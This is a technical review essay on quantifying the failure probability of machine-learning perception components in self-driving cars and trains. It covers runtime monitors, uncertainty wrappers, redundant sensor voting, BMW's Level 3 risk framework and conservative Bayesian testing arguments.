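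When the monitor runs on the same test images as the recogniser, a simpler way to credit it is to count only the misses it fails to mark. In the published example, 115 of the 200 misses get no warning. The upper bound for 115 events in 100,000 is about 0.0016. Adding the undetected out-of-scope use brings the total to 0.0019, which meets the target as long as the labels are correct. The published method applied to the same data first bounds all 200 misses, at about 0.0026, then takes off 30%, for a total of about 0.0021 with out-of-scope use included, which exceeds the target. The direct count gives a lower total because the published method assumes both that misses are as common as the data allow and that the monitor is as poor as the data allow.

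Separate figures are still useful when the evidence comes from different sources, for example if a supplier has tested the monitor on its own images. They also show an auditor what each part contributes. But developers who have the joint data would lose evidence if they didn't use that data directly.

### Good recognisers and untested monitors

A better recogniser leaves fewer misses for testing its monitor. Even the 200 misses in the published example are more than any of the five stages would permit. If the monitor caught 63 of 148 misses, the same proportion as in the example, the lower bound on its catch rate would fall from 0.30 to 0.28. If the recogniser missed only 15 signs and the monitor caught 6, the bound would be about 0.06.

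This hardly matters at a target of 0.002, since a recogniser with 15 misses would pass without any monitor. It matters for strict targets, where the developers need both a very low miss rate and a monitor with a proven detection rate. They could test the monitor on misses from an earlier version of the recogniser or on unusually difficult images, but they would then have to argue that it does as well on the final version's failures, which may be of a different kind.

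*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports a much higher detection rate. Its monitor checks a pedestrian detector against a written rule that while a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the detector must report the person with a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 simulated drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures, or 93.5%. At the confidence level used in the stop-sign example, this result supports a rate of only about 63%. The drives were also deliberately difficult, so their failures are not a representative sample of failures on the road. In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rule did not cover.

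A monitor also has to avoid false alarms. One that marks every image as doubtful has a detection rate of 1, and the formula gives it a near-perfect score, although the car would slow down or hand over to the driver at every junction. Yang and Wang saw no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, which is still consistent with a rate of up to 3.6% at 95% confidence. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use three measures for this reason. Safety gain covers the dangerous images that a monitor rejects, residual hazard covers the dangerous images that it accepts, and availability cost covers the safe images that it rejects. The stop-sign calculation covers only the first two, so developers who use it need to set a separate limit on the third.

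### Several bounds at once

Kläs and colleagues attach the confidence level of 0.9999 to the final result, but that result depends on five estimates. If each of the five has a 0.0001 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 0.0005. The general rule, called the union bound, is that

joint confidence ≥ 1 − (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₖ),

where αᵢ is the chance that the i-th estimate is on the wrong side of the truth. It holds whether or not the errors are related, which is convenient here because the estimates for the recogniser and the monitor may come from the same images. Five bounds at 0.9999 therefore guarantee a joint confidence of 0.9995.

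To restore overall confidence to 0.9999, the developers can require 0.99998 confidence in each estimate. This makes little difference for the test results. The permitted number of misses on tests alone falls by about five, and the lower bound on the monitor's detection rate falls from 0.30 to 0.29. The union bound is also conservative, because one estimate can be slightly wrong without making the total wrong if the others leave enough margin.

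The out-of-scope probability usually can't come from statistics alone, so it also requires expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues ask only that the experts be sufficiently pessimistic for the stated confidence level. If the experts are 95% sure that this probability is no more than 0.0005, the union bound guarantees slightly less than 95% confidence for the whole argument, however many images the developers test. For a total confidence level of 0.9999, the experts would have to be wrong less than once in 10,000 such judgements, and few people could show a record like that.

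The two meanings of confidence also stop being interchangeable here. The experts' 95% is a degree of belief, so combining it with the test result's 0.9999 makes sense only if the assessor treats 0.9999 as a degree of belief too. An assessor who does this is implicitly adopting a prior distribution.

### How an uncertainty wrapper works

A monitor needs a way to recognise doubtful outputs. One method Kläs and colleagues have in mind comes from their own institute, Fraunhofer IESE. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019) proposed enclosing an AI model in a second component that estimates how likely each output is to be wrong. The wrapper treats the model as a black box, so it works with any kind of model and does not depend on the model's own confidence scores, which are often too high.

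Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, explain how developers build one:

1. They list the conditions that could make an input harder to read, such as rain, a dirty lens or a distant object, and find a way to measure each. For rain this could be a rain sensor or a second network trained to recognise it.
2. They train a decision tree, which sorts the inputs by these conditions into groups with similar error rates.
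3. They run fresh, representative data through the tree, count the errors in each group and compute an upper bound on the group's error rate at a chosen confidence level.
4. They add a separate check of the operating scope, based for example on the GPS position.

On the road, the tree assigns each new image to a group. The wrapper combines that group's bound with the estimated probability that the car is out of scope. If the result is above a threshold, the car can treat the output as doubtful.

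An expert can read a decision tree and check whether its groups make sense. But its estimates jump at the boundaries between groups, so a pedestrian 14.9 metres away may get a very different estimate from one at 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated pedestrian images. Random forests, which average many trees, gave the most promising estimates, but they are harder to interpret and take longer to run.

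Each group needs enough data of its own, because the error bound is calculated separately for each group. Splitting the data into smaller groups makes the estimates more specific but weakens each one. A group of 200 images without a single error supports an error bound of only 3.4% at 99.9% confidence. To support a bound of 0.2% at 99.99% confidence, a group needs about 4,600 images without an error, as many as the whole test needed under the zero-failure rule.

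Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested a wrapper on German traffic signs. They used series of photographs taken as a car approached a sign and added realistic combinations of rain, haze, glare, dirt and other defects, based on German weather records and street locations. The recogniser misclassified 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth image. The wrapper, which also used the degree of agreement between successive answers, put 65.9% of cases in its best group, with a guaranteed error rate of at most 0.72% at 99.9% confidence.

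So a recogniser that is wrong in more than one case in 20 can be wrong in fewer than one in 100 of the cases that its wrapper approves. This is the strongest evidence that runtime estimates can support claims that overall test results can't. But the car would have to treat the third of cases that the wrapper doesn't approve with caution. The guaranteed rate is also 3.6 times the stop-sign target, although it covers every misread sign and not only missed stop signs.

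In the same experiment, Groß and colleagues multiplied the error estimates for successive images as if they were independent, and found the resulting estimates overconfident at almost every level. Whatever spoils one image, such as a dirty lens or low sun, usually spoils the next.

That dependence may also affect the wrapper's own guarantees. The researchers computed the bounds from 392 original series, each used 28 times with different weather and other defects. The usual formula for an upper bound assumes that the images are independent, but hundreds of images of the same physical sign are not. The true confidence is therefore probably lower than 99.9%, though it is hard to judge by how much. The 99.9% also applies to each group separately, and a tree of the depth they allowed can have up to 256 groups. With that many groups, the union bound guarantees only a 74% chance that all the bounds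 are correct.

### Detectors that get no credit

Many researchers have built detectors that learn what normal inputs look like and raise an alarm when something differs. Kläs and colleagues recommend using them to detect out-of-scope use, but consider it questionable to include them in the calculation. To measure a detection rate, testers need a representative sample of the things to be detected. Testing provides such a sample of missed stop signs, but nobody can draw a fair sample of out-of-scope uses, because they include everything the developers failed to foresee. Testers can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm on German streets, or compare two detectors on a collection of strange images, but neither measures the share of real out-of-scope uses that a detector will catch.

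The GPS check is different because it can definitely establish whether the car is abroad, and fleet data show how often that happens. In the example, half of out-of-scope uses happen abroad, and the check gets credit for those. The other half, which includes redesigned signs and changed streets, counts in full as undetected failures, even if the car has a sophisticated detector that would catch many of them.

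Dario and colleagues divide monitors along similar lines, using a system that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. One monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits, a kind of rule that engineers can verify and certify. Applied to the training data, it showed that only 7,868 of 12,212 images were within the system's intended operating limits. But when the researchers added fog, blur or noise to the images, the position data stayed the same, so this monitor could not detect the change and they needed monitors that learn from data.

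A further weakness of learned detectors is that spotting unusual inputs is not the same as spotting errors. A model can read a strange image correctly and misread an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues therefore distinguish detectors that look for unusual inputs from those that look for signs of error inside the model or in its output, and they want developers to judge the second kind by the errors it catches. This matches the calculation, where d is the share of misses that a monitor marks, so a detector that is very good at spotting unusual images may still have a low d.

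*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) instead keeps the monitor outside the calculation. Testing produces a certified bound on the failure probability under stated conditions. If conditions go beyond those limits, for example in extreme weather, the monitor triggers a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a safe state. This keeps the statistics simple, but a monitor can fail to detect that conditions have changed. Leaving that possibility out of the certificate amounts to assuming perfect detection, which would mean setting g to 1 in the stop-sign formula.

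### Applications since 2022

Kläs and colleagues planned to try out their structure on several real applications and to extend it to biased and incomplete data. Later work has covered parts of this plan. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes an industrial project in which the institute and the automotive engineering firm IAV applied a wrapper to an existing AI component.

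*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to blood tests. A flow cytometer shines lasers at blood cells one at a time, and small neural networks classify each cell from the scattered light. The wrapper estimates the chance of error for every cell. The researchers added up these chances to get upper and lower limits for the proportion of each cell type in a patient's sample, which is the figure a doctor needs. The 2.3 million measurements used to compute the bounds came from only 33 donors, so the doubt about whether the data are independent applies here too.

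Both this study and the one on traffic signs left out the scope check, because all the data came from within the intended scope. That is reasonable for an experiment on input quality, but it means neither tested the scope term, which took up a quarter of the target in the stop-sign example.

Wrong labels have had some attention too. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) presents pyAC, a software framework with which data scientists build part of an assurance case in the notebooks they already use for analysis. Each claim links to the code that produced its evidence, so an auditor can rerun it. In the paper's example, an algorithm searches a set of traffic-sign images for suspicious labels, and people check and correct them. The researchers count this as reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. It should lower ℓ, but the example does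 not estimate how many wrong labels are left, which the calculation requires. None of these applications gives values for all five terms for a single component.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), at another Fraunhofer institute, in Munich, combine the evidence differently. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, they divide the support for a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Their example is a component that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then add some uncertainty by hand because the test data might be poor. During operation, belief grows slowly while missed cones stay within a limit and drops at once when they exceed it.

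This approach penalises doubtful data less than Kläs and colleagues do, because a possible wrong label adds to the uncertainty instead of counting as a miss, as it does in the stop-sign calculation. The result is easy to update, but the size of the added uncertainty is a matter of judgement. The result also describes how well the evidence supports a claim, rather than giving a maximum failure probability to compare with a target. The update rule deliberately departs from Bayesian statistics so that it reacts quickly to unfavourable evidence. It also requires knowing which cones are really there, and that information is available in a simulator but not on a real road.

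A single failure rate, such as the one in the stop-sign calculation, depends on how often each operating condition occurs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a recogniser misses 0.1% of stop signs in dry weather and 1.1% in rain. If it rains 10% of the time, the average is 0.2%, exactly on target. In a month when it rains 30% of the time, the average doubles to 0.4%, although the recogniser hasn't changed and the car has stayed within its scope. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) addresses this by keeping a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, and weighting it by how often that combination occurs. When it is unclear which conditions applied, the method divides each new observation among the possible combinations. Applied to a pedestrian detector, the method revealed conditions with poor performance or too little data that a single overall rate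 had hidden.

Herd and colleagues doubt that anyone can extend such a calculation to a whole vehicle, because a statistical model of every dependence between the parts would be hard to build and prone to error. They note that complete statistical evidence for an entire system is "typically neither available nor required" in industry today. Safety cases instead combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest. CUBICS is meant to supply such numbers one component at a time, and its developers have not yet tested how the results for several components combine.

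## The view that system design can support the number

Despite such doubts, BMW's engineers calculated whole-vehicle risk for their first Level 3 system, the Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams. Werling and colleagues describe the framework behind its development and regulatory approval. SAE International, an engineering association, defines the levels. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away while the system is on, but must take over on request. In the paper's simplified specification, the car hands back control in rain, before roadworks and exits, and when the jam clears. If the driver doesn't respond, it stops in its lane.

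Without a driver to correct the car's mistakes, road tests would take many years. Werling and colleagues call this the approval trap and blame it on building the car first and measuring its failure rate afterwards. They propose designing the car so that engineers can measure its parts separately and calculate how often the parts will fail together.

### Three sensors and a vote

Suppose a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three sensors detect the person. With this two-out-of-three vote, one faulty sensor can neither prevent a necessary stop nor cause an unnecessary one. The engineers collect 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, in which one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two.

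A sensor that missed nobody in 1,000 encounters may still fail occasionally, so Werling and colleagues don't set its failure probability to zero. They start from a prior distribution that gives equal weight to every probability from 0 to 1. After the test, the mean of the updated distribution is (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), so the three estimates are

p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002.

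The car fails to brake if any two sensors miss the pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the probability is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The last term corrects for triple failures, which the other terms count three times. To reach the same estimate by testing only the whole system, the engineers would need about 91,000 encounters without a failure. Werling and colleagues round this to 100,000 and conclude that the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

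However, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is an average over what the engineers believe after the test, not an upper bound with a stated confidence. Under the union bound, 95% confidence in the whole result requires about 98.3% confidence for each sensor. The three upper bounds are 0.41%, 0.60% and 0.77%, which combine to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, nine times the published figure. Demonstrating that combined bound by testing the whole system would take about 29,000 encounters without a failure, so the reduction in testing is still large but closer to a factor of 30.

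It grows as the target gets stricter. For BMW's scenario of a partly blocked lane, where the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per encounter, the table compares the number of encounters needed if nothing fails during the test.

| | Testing the whole system | Testing three sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 million | 2,450 |
| Upper bound of 5 × 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence | 6 million | 10,000 |

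Engineers could conceivably stage a few thousand encounters on a test track. This reduction in testing depends entirely on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume in this first analysis because the sensors work on different physical principles. If a shared cause made two sensors fail together once in two million encounters, that alone would account for the entire permitted failure rate, and a few thousand test runs would almost certainly not reveal it.

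### From a traffic scene to an injury rate

The full method starts with a list of hazard scenarios, the traffic situations in which a mistake by the car could hurt someone. At this stage the engineers ignore what caused the mistake. The list doesn't need a rainy version of every scenario, for example, because late braking has the same consequences whether or not rain caused it. The engineers can then accept the risk, write a safety requirement or change the product. In one example, they recommend dropping automatic lane changes because the sensors could not plausibly make the feature safe enough. Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list, and the calculated risk leaves out any scenario that nobody thinks of.

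Next, the engineers decide how to measure each component's shortcomings, using what they call safety performance variables. In the blocked-lane scenario, the variable for each sensor is the distance at which it locates the obstacle accurately enough. They record a distance because a late detection can still reduce the impact speed, whereas a pass-or-fail measure would treat it as if the car hadn't braked at all. From 60 km/h, a car that brakes at the paper's rate of 7 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop. If it starts braking 15 metres before the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h.

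The engineers also need to know which conditions affect the detection distance. The paper considers four: the obstacle's sideways position, its angle, the car's speed and rain. Changing one condition at a time takes five combinations, and 20 runs of each make 100. In the example, this identified position and speed as important. A factorial design instead tests all 16 combinations of high and low values, with six runs of each, for a total of 96. It also showed that the angle matters and that the angle's effect depends on speed, and its estimates were about a third more precise.

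Werling and colleagues generated these results from a known formula, which shows what went wrong with the simpler design. In the formula, the angle has no effect at low speed and a large effect at high speed. The engineers had changed the angle only at low speed, so they would have seen no effect and left it out of the model. Such an omission matters most for conditions that affect several sensors at once, which the framework retains even when their effect on each sensor is weak.

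A Bayesian network connects all these variables. It is a diagram in which arrows lead to each variable from those that directly affect it, its "parents". The probability of any complete set of values is then a product:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × f(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

The engineers can estimate each term from a different source. Customer cars provide data on traffic, track tests on detection distances, and accident research on injuries. The network also accounts for how the terms depend on each other. For example, rain shortens detection distances and makes the road slippery, so a model that treated the two effects as unrelated would underestimate the risk.

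Finally, a computer draws random versions of the encounter from the network. In each one, the second sensor to detect the obstacle determines when the car brakes, because it completes the vote. If the car is travelling at speed v₀ and starts braking at distance d with deceleration a, it hits the obstacle at speed

v = √(v₀² − 2ad),

or stops in time if the expression under the root is negative. An injury model gives the probability that a collision at that speed severely injures or kills someone, and the average over all the draws is the risk per encounter.

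### Over budget

For the blocked lane, 100,000 draws gave a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At 0.02 encounters per hour, that is 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ such injuries per hour. The rate for this one scenario is more than seven times the human rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which the car has to beat across all scenarios combined.

The paper gives a margin of error of about 19% at 95% confidence, but this covers only the randomness of the simulation. More draws would shrink the margin even if the network were wrong.

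The engineers then used sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input contributes to the result. The car's speed contributed most, because at higher speeds the sensors detected the obstacle later and the car needed more distance to stop. More precise control of the brakes would hardly have helped. The engineers could have stopped the sensors from waiting for repeated readings before reporting an obstacle, but this would have caused more false braking. They could also have lowered the system's top speed, but then the system would have been available too rarely.

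The engineers found a better solution in customer data, which showed that vehicles were ending up between lanes because the next lane was congested. They limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it, setting the limit to bring the total risk back within budget. A road test of the whole car might have shown that it was too dangerous, but would not have pointed to this remedy.

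Strigini accepts this use of clear-box models but doubts the final number, which is only as reliable as the list of scenarios and the arrows in the diagram.

### What stays outside the calculation

The published figures are illustrative, so they cannot settle that doubt. Werling and colleagues don't publish the actual risk estimate for the Personal Pilot L3. They report that the system is performing as expected on the road, but they give no figures.

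The calculation leaves out software bugs, which fall under the process requirements of ISO 26262. In the example, the vote-counting code must meet level B of that standard, so the developers check it with an automatic analysis tool and run tests that execute every line and branch.

These requirements treat redundancy differently from the risk calculation. ISO 26262 lets developers lower the level of redundant parts only if each part could meet the original safety requirement alone. None of the three sensors can do that, which is why the car has three. Each must therefore keep the full level, so the vote greatly reduces the calculated risk but does not ease the requirements for software development. Werling and colleagues want a revised standard to link its levels to failure probabilities, as IEC 61508 does, and to let developers set the acceptable risk separately.

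The calculation does not replace road testing either. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, under which "a similar amount of real-world test driving" as for current Level 2 systems "seems appropriate" for Level 3. They point out that the usual way of deriving the test distance would require an infeasible amount of driving at higher levels. The draft's suggestion is therefore reasonable only if other evidence makes up for the missing distance, and a calculation like BMW's is an obvious candidate.

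### A saving without independent failures

Redundancy is not the only reason that component data can go further than whole-vehicle data. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, study a car that drives along a straight road at constant speed and has to stop for stationary objects. They split the risk in two:

expected collisions = expected obstacles × probability of hitting an obstacle.

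Suppose road data show fewer than one obstacle per 100 km, and perception tests show that the car misses fewer than one in 1,000 obstacles. The car then has less than one collision per 100,000 km. The union bound gives the confidence in this result from the confidence in the two estimates. The argument doesn't require failures to be independent, but the obstacles in the perception tests must be representative of those on the road.

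Independence would matter if the developers wanted to count the car's repeated chances to detect an object. The car takes several images as it approaches and needs only one detection to brake. Because successive images are similar, Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the car misses the object in all of them or in none. If the miss probability is one in 1,000 per image, the car then misses the object once in 1,000 approaches. With three images and independent failures, it would do so only once in a billion. The researchers assume independence only when arguing that a car is unsafe. If it fails to meet the target even under that favourable assumption, the developers can't blame the result on excessive caution.

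This approach still requires much less driving than testing the whole car. For a target of one collision per million km at 90% confidence, developers need 15,922 perception tests and about 26,500 km of road data, by the paper's calculation. Each of the two studies then has an 80% chance of success if the true values are half the permitted ones, so both succeed about 64% of the time. A car with a true rate of one collision per four million km would need a road test of about 3.9 million km, roughly 150 times the distance, for a 75% chance of passing with at most one collision allowed. The road data also remain valid when the developers change the camera, whereas a test of the whole car would have to start again.

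Vaicenavicius and colleagues present this as a teaching example. It ignores the harm from unnecessary braking, so a car that braked constantly would meet the target. A realistic analysis would need to estimate how often false alarms occur and how often they lead to rear-end collisions. Complex systems may also fail mainly through rare combinations of conditions, and the researchers concede that brute-force testing may be the only way to find these combinations in black-box systems.

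### Six weak detectors on a train

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) rely on redundancy much more heavily than BMW does. They consider freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h with no staff on board. The detector may wrongly report a clear track at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour. This corresponds to safety integrity level 3, which they think is strict enough because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

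Their detector has three modules, each with one channel that uses a neural network and one that uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. A collision therefore requires all six channels to miss the same obstacle.

Current image recognition is far from the target. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, so that both channels of a module miss 0.04² = 0.16%. They also assume that the detector encounters an obstacle or badly degraded images twice a day. A single module would then fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour (the paper prints a lower figure, which doesn't follow from its inputs). For three modules the rate is

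(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

almost 300 times better than required. Developers can check a 4% miss rate with a modest number of images, so the design seems to turn an impossible test into an easy one.

The calculated rate is this low almost entirely because the six probabilities are multiplied. If the channels always missed the same obstacles, the rate would be 3.3 × 10⁻³ per hour, nearly ten million times higher. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether the channels are independent, and would retrain or redesign the network if the channels failed the test.

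The design also produces more false alarms, because any one channel can stop the train. That may be tolerable for a freight train, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason can cause a crash. Suppose each of three sensors gives a false alarm in one in 1,000 checks. If any sensor can trigger the brakes, false braking occurs in about three in 1,000 checks. If two must agree and their errors are independent, it occurs in about three in a million. BMW's vote reduces false braking in this way, but it provides less protection against missed obstacles.

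Like BMW, Gleirscher and colleagues leave programming faults out of the calculation because they assume that development to safety integrity level 4 removes the dangerous ones. They also acknowledge that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults. Using redundancy against a neural network's errors goes beyond the standard.

### Inside a learned classifier

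All these calculations need a failure probability for the AI component itself. Counting errors on test images is the simplest way to obtain one, but *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* proposes a method that extracts more evidence from each image. It estimates λ, the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong. The researchers divide all possible inputs into small cells and weight them by frequency, as in scenario-based testing:

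λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that a real input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The first quantity describes the operational profile, meaning how often different inputs occur in use. The second describes local robustness, meaning how well the classifier copes with small changes to an input.

The extra evidence comes from local robustness. Two images that differ very slightly almost always show the same thing, so once someone has labelled an image as a stop sign, the researchers can generate many slight variations of it and reuse the label.

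The method assumes that the data reflect actual use, although developers often give a training set equal numbers of each type of object. It also assumes that everything within a cell has the same correct label. Most cells contain no data, and in those cells the researchers take the classifier's own majority answer as correct.

That last assumption may explain a discrepancy in the researchers' results. They first tried the method on artificial data, points in a square that a network had to sort into two classes. With 62,500 cells, they estimated an error probability of 0.49%, but the network got 1.8% of the test points wrong. If the data reflect actual use, as they assume, the test error directly estimates the same probability, so the two figures should be similar. The researchers attribute the gap to the network's robustness. The network may instead be consistently wrong in some empty cells,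 which the method would count as consistently right.

The published upper bound, 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, is also doubtful. It is barely above the estimate of 0.4891%, and it agrees with the researchers' formula only if the figures they list as variances are standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be about 0.9%.

For photographs, there are far too many cells to examine them all. The researchers therefore compress each image into a few numbers (8 or 16 in their experiments with standard image sets), estimate the operational profile from those numbers, and test a random selection of cells. They have to assume that this selection is the main source of uncertainty and that errors in the estimated profile are negligible.

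The method can still show things that test accuracy alone does not. The researchers tried adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it. For an underwater robot in a simulator, this reduced the estimated error probability. For a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, average precision (a measure of detection accuracy) fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. The researchers warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

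The underwater robot also shows how a component's failure probability could enter a calculation for the whole system. The robot inspects pipelines and other equipment, and a fault tree traces how misclassifying an object could bring it too close to that equipment. The researchers suggest using the record of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark for how often this would be acceptable. But they expect data on that record to be lacking, and urge the industry to start collecting it. Until then, the fault tree can show how a misclassification might lead to a collision, but not how many misclassifications would be acceptable.

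## The view that earlier evidence should count as prior confidence

BMW's engineers used their knowledge of a car's design to calculate its failure rate. An assessor can also turn such knowledge into prior confidence, which a test of the whole car then raises or lowers. The assessor must judge how likely the car is to be as safe as its developers intended, but doesn't need a complete list of scenarios or a diagram of how the parts affect each other.

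Suppose two self-driving cars have each covered 50 million miles without a death. One has a simple, thoroughly checked emergency-stop subsystem that uses no neural network. The other relies on neural networks for everything. The zero-failure rule gives both cars the same bound, although anyone who had read the design documents would trust the first one more.

In Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 example, the assessor needed a prior confidence of 45.8%, but the example left open how anyone could justify such a figure. Later work is about how little an assessor has to justify and what the assessor can then claim. Much of it comes from Littlewood and Strigini's research group, the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London.

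### The trouble with a convenient prior

Bayesian inference normally needs a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every range of failure rates. Hardly any assessors have beliefs that detailed, so they usually pick a standard curve that looks plausible or keeps the algebra simple. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that the curve adds unjustified assumptions. This may do no harm when there are many failures, because the data outweigh the curve, but with one failure or none, the shape of the curve can determine the result.

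Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call the apparent caution of a uniform prior deceptive. Such a prior gives equal weight to every failure probability from 0 to 1, which implies that the system will fail half the time. Suppose an assessor gives a program a 50% chance of having no dangerous fault, and uses a uniform prior for its failure probability if it does have one. The program then handles 1,000 demands without failing. The uniform prior had put 99% of its weight on failure probabilities above 1%, and a program that bad would almost certainly have failed by now. The assessor therefore becomes 99.9% sure that the program has no dangerous fault, and gives it only one chance in 2,000 of failing in the next 1,000 demands.

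But the assessor had no evidence that a faulty program would fail often. If it would fail only about once in 1,100 demands, the same test leaves a 17% chance of failure in the next 1,000. The two answers differ by a factor of more than 300, and the assessor's knowledge is consistent with both.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured this effect differently. An assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% sure that the next 46 will succeed. The researchers then kept only the probability that this prior gives to three ranges of failure probability: up to one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above that. Under the least favourable prior that matches those three values, the assessor needs 46,861 failure-free demands for the same confidence. The shape of the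 uniform prior within those ranges had therefore stood in for about nine tenths of these demands.

### The worst case that fits the evidence

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence can justify, rather than a full prior distribution. The assessor then uses the prior distribution that fits those beliefs and gives the claim the least support after the test. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses this method for a robot's catastrophic failures, where there are too few data to justify any particular prior distribution.

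For a self-driving car, Zhao and colleagues start from two beliefs about the death rate per mile:

- The assessor has prior confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, the developers' engineering goal.
- The rate cannot be lower than some floor, because even perfect software cannot stop a tyre from bursting. Their example uses 10⁻¹⁵.

The claim is that the rate is at most p, which is a weaker claim than ε. The car drives n miles without a death. To find the worst prior, consider where it could put its probability:

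1. Rates between ε and p would satisfy the claim, so the worst prior gives them nothing. It puts the whole of the doubt, 1 − θ, on rates that violate the claim.
2. Among those, a rate just above p is the hardest to rule out, because a much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone during the test.
3. Among the rates up to ε, the worst choice is ε itself, because it makes a test without deaths least likely.

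The worst prior therefore has only two points, ε and p. By Bayes' theorem, the assessor's confidence in the claim after the test is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

These two values give a lower limit on the confidence of anyone who holds the two stated beliefs, even someone who thinks the car's death rate could be some other value. The formula assumes that each mile is independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to cases where the miles are not independent.

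### How many miles a belief is worth

Zhao and colleagues use the American death rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and suppose the developers aimed for a car 100 times safer, so ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. The assessor wants to be 95% sure the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues work out the cases θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.9, and the table adds three more values and the matching odds.

| Prior confidence θ that the car is 100 times safer | Prior odds | Miles without a death needed |
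|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 to 9 | 476 million |
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 273 million |
| 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 144 million |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 69 million |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | None |

Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1, and every 64 million miles without a death doubles the odds. Starting from even odds, reaching 19 to 1 takes about as many miles as the 275 million in the classical calculation. Starting from 9 to 1, the odds need to slightly more than double. An assessor who starts at 19 to 1 is already sure enough without further testing.

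The classical figure of 275 million miles therefore seems less cautious than people usually assume. In this setting, it is enough only for an assessor who already gives the car about an even chance of being 100 times safer than a human driver. A sceptic who puts that chance at 10% needs 200 million more miles.

At the other end of the table, where θ = 0.9, 69 million miles without a death is enough because the assessor was nearly convinced beforehand. The road test would be poor evidence on its own, since a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of passing it. The claim therefore rests mostly on the argument for θ, and a small error in θ substantially changes the mileage required. If θ should have been 0.85, the car needed to drive 112 million miles.

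Prior confidence saves less testing when the required confidence is much higher than θ. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the stop-sign recogniser's miss probability is at most 0.0002, a tenth of the permitted rate. Reaching 99.99% confidence in the target of 0.002 still takes about 3,900 images without a miss, compared with 4,600 under the zero-failure rule, because the test still has to raise the odds from 9:1 to 9,999:1.

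The method also never supports a limit stricter than ε, however far the car drives. The assessor has not specified how the probability is spread below ε, so the worst prior puts none of it below the stricter limit.

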